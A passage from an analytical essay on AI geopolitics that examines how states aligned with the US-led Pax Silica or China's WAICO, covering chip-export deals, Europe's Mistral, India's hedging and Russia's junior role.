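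On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it in full. The signatories agreed on what they should protect together:

- Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
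- Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power supplies, networks and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend.

They also proposed five working groups on regulation, uses of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the participants discussed what these groups could deliver within six months. The declaration is only an agreement on definitions until the groups produce something.

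The benefits differ greatly between members, and they come mostly from separate deals with Washington.

| Member | What it gives | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Safeguards against diversion, investment in American data centres, help against Iran | Advanced chips without a licence for its government and approved companies |
| India | Engineers, mineral processing, a large market | A place in American supply chains, with no stated quantity of chips |
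| Israel | Experience in defence and computer security | Joint protection against leaks, and less dependence on outside suppliers |
| Singapore | Support for both declarations | A seat in the working groups |
| United States | A promise to share AI technology | Partners' factories and minerals, and their help in enforcing controls |

Membership does not guarantee access to advanced chips, as Singapore's case shows. Around the time Singapore signed in San Francisco, Washington issued the rule on overseas data centres, which requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore.

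Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said in a speech at the Hudson Institute that "we must ensure American-led systems are the global default". New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that he told Congress the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them. A partner could reasonably conclude that Washington wants it to be dependent too. There has already been resistance in the Philippines, which offered land for a 4,000-acre industrial hub. The head of the agency that manages the land said that his government had refused an American request to run the hub under American law. Helberg replied that the United States had wanted legal certainty for investors and had not sought diplomatic immunity.

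### Europe and Mistral

The European Union and Germany signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, and Italy signed in July. None of them signed at the San Francisco meeting, but that meeting was for the group's earliest members, so they probably had not refused to sign.

European governments were already paying for alternatives. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, most of it from private companies. The plan included €20 billion for a few very large computing centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The same week, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, of which the UAE had pledged €30 billion to €50 billion.

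Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, is the best-known European developer of large models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. It was also planning a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In 2024 the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google each spent more than 25 times what Mistral raised in that round on capital investment.

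Europeans had reasons to doubt that they could rely on American technology. The Biden rule exempted 18 allies from its chip caps, but only ten of the EU's 27 members were among them. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after Washington imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court. These worries fit Layne's idea of leash-slipping, because Europeans feared depending on the United States rather than being attacked by it.

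Mistral makes Europe only partly independent of American AI. If Washington or an American company cut off access to American models, European governments could use Mistral's. If Washington cut off chips, Mistral would struggle like everyone else who relies on them. European hedging therefore weakens American threats to withhold models, but only slightly weakens threats to withhold chips.

### India between two groups

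India approved its own AI programme in March 2024, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, much of it for giving researchers and start-ups cheap computing. In January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, India's technology minister announced that the country would build its own large language model. DeepSeek's success with fewer chips than the AI leaders encouraged India to try.

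India, which was not a founder of Pax Silica, joined on 20 February 2026, six months after Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent. News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) lists India's contributions, including engineers and the capacity to process critical minerals. The US and Indian governments also committed to light regulation of AI.

India has more reason than most countries to fear China. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in 2020, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps within weeks. But both countries belong to BRICS, which India chaired in 2026 when Xi made his AI proposals to its members. India still stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's main project in AI diplomacy. Vajiram & Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation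 Organization* (2026) points out that of the five countries that made up BRICS until 2023, only India stayed out.

India's choices are closer to hedging than to neutrality. It sided with the United States on supply chains, stayed in a group where China is the largest economy, and set up a programme to fund domestic models. The programme's budget of about $250 million a year is too small to produce a rival to the leading models, but it can support Indian languages and public services if access to foreign models becomes expensive or uncertain.

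### China's organisation, Russia and Chinese models

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement creating WAICO, based in Shanghai, on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) counts 37 members by August, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. A later signature brought the total to 38. WAICO is meant to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the United Nations in governing the technology. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

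WAICO's members bring China votes and markets, but few AI resources. The Asset's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* reports that Malaysia, Brazil and Russia are the only members besides China in the top 30 of a British index of AI capacity. An alliance would have to add chips, money or researchers to balance American power, and WAICO adds little of any of them. It was also slow to start, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first member to approve the agreement only in November.

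Russia was a founding signatory and adopted the agreement by a decree effective 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia ranks only 29th on the index. Since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western export controls have barred it from buying advanced chips, and Taiwan's largest chipmaker has stopped producing Russian designs. At the start of 2025 Putin ordered his government and Sberbank, the country's largest bank and a leading AI developer, to work more closely with China. Russia therefore accepts being China's junior partner to resist the United States, which it regards as the greater danger. It also has no alternative to China, so its choice does not show that an American AI lead drives states towards Beijing.

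Countries use Chinese models whether or not they side with China. In November 2025, shortly before Singapore became a founder of Pax Silica, its national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Qwen. Earlier versions had used American models. Australia and several other governments barred DeepSeek from official devices that year because they distrusted how it handled data. Malaysia tried to go further than Singapore. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national project that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but the ministry retracted the statement within days. Using a free Chinese model is less likely to annoy Washington than buying Chinese hardware.

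### Fear, gain and dependence

Several of the states that joined the American side offer little evidence of how a rival would respond to a commanding lead. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain are treaty allies, so American AI adds to the strength that protects them. They could not win the race, so they gave up no chance of first place by joining. China has no such protection, and American military planners prepare to fight it.

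Walt's theory, in which states oppose whoever threatens them most, predicts that countries afraid of China would join the American group, as Japan, India and the Philippines did. But Vietnam, Malaysia, Brunei and the Philippines all dispute Chinese claims in the South China Sea, and only the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The other three joined WAICO. They may fear Beijing's anger more than they trust Washington's help, or they may think membership commits them to too little to matter.

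Gulf alignments fit Walt's theory better if the threat is Iran. The UAE sided with the United States, which was bombing Iran, while Iran joined WAICO. But a theory is hard to disprove when it lets an observer choose the threat after seeing the alignment, and the Iran case does not depend on how far ahead American AI is.

Schweller expected states to join the stronger side for profit, and the chip deals support this view. The UAE received what it wanted after G42 had given up Chinese hardware and the country had helped in a war. Kazakhstan has gained from both sides. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in Shanghai, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At least one later list also places Singapore in both groups. States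 that join for gain can leave when the gain ends, and a new licence requirement like the one on chips for Singapore could make partners question the benefit of having joined.

Dependence on American chips cannot explain why countries chose different sides, because almost all of them depend on Nvidia. Brazil and Malaysia need its chips as much as India does, yet they joined WAICO. Dependence better explains what they avoid. G42 gave up Huawei equipment, and Malaysia dropped its Huawei plan at once. Of the nine partners that signed in San Francisco, five (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had faced caps under the Biden rule, so they knew Washington could ration chips.

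The American advantage in chips therefore gave Washington influence over states that could not make their own. Europe, India and the UAE nevertheless kept building alternatives, and Washington had no such influence over Russia once it had cut off the supply. China can make some chips itself, and its largest companies had begun to do without the American chips they were still allowed to buy, so the same pressure has much less effect on it.
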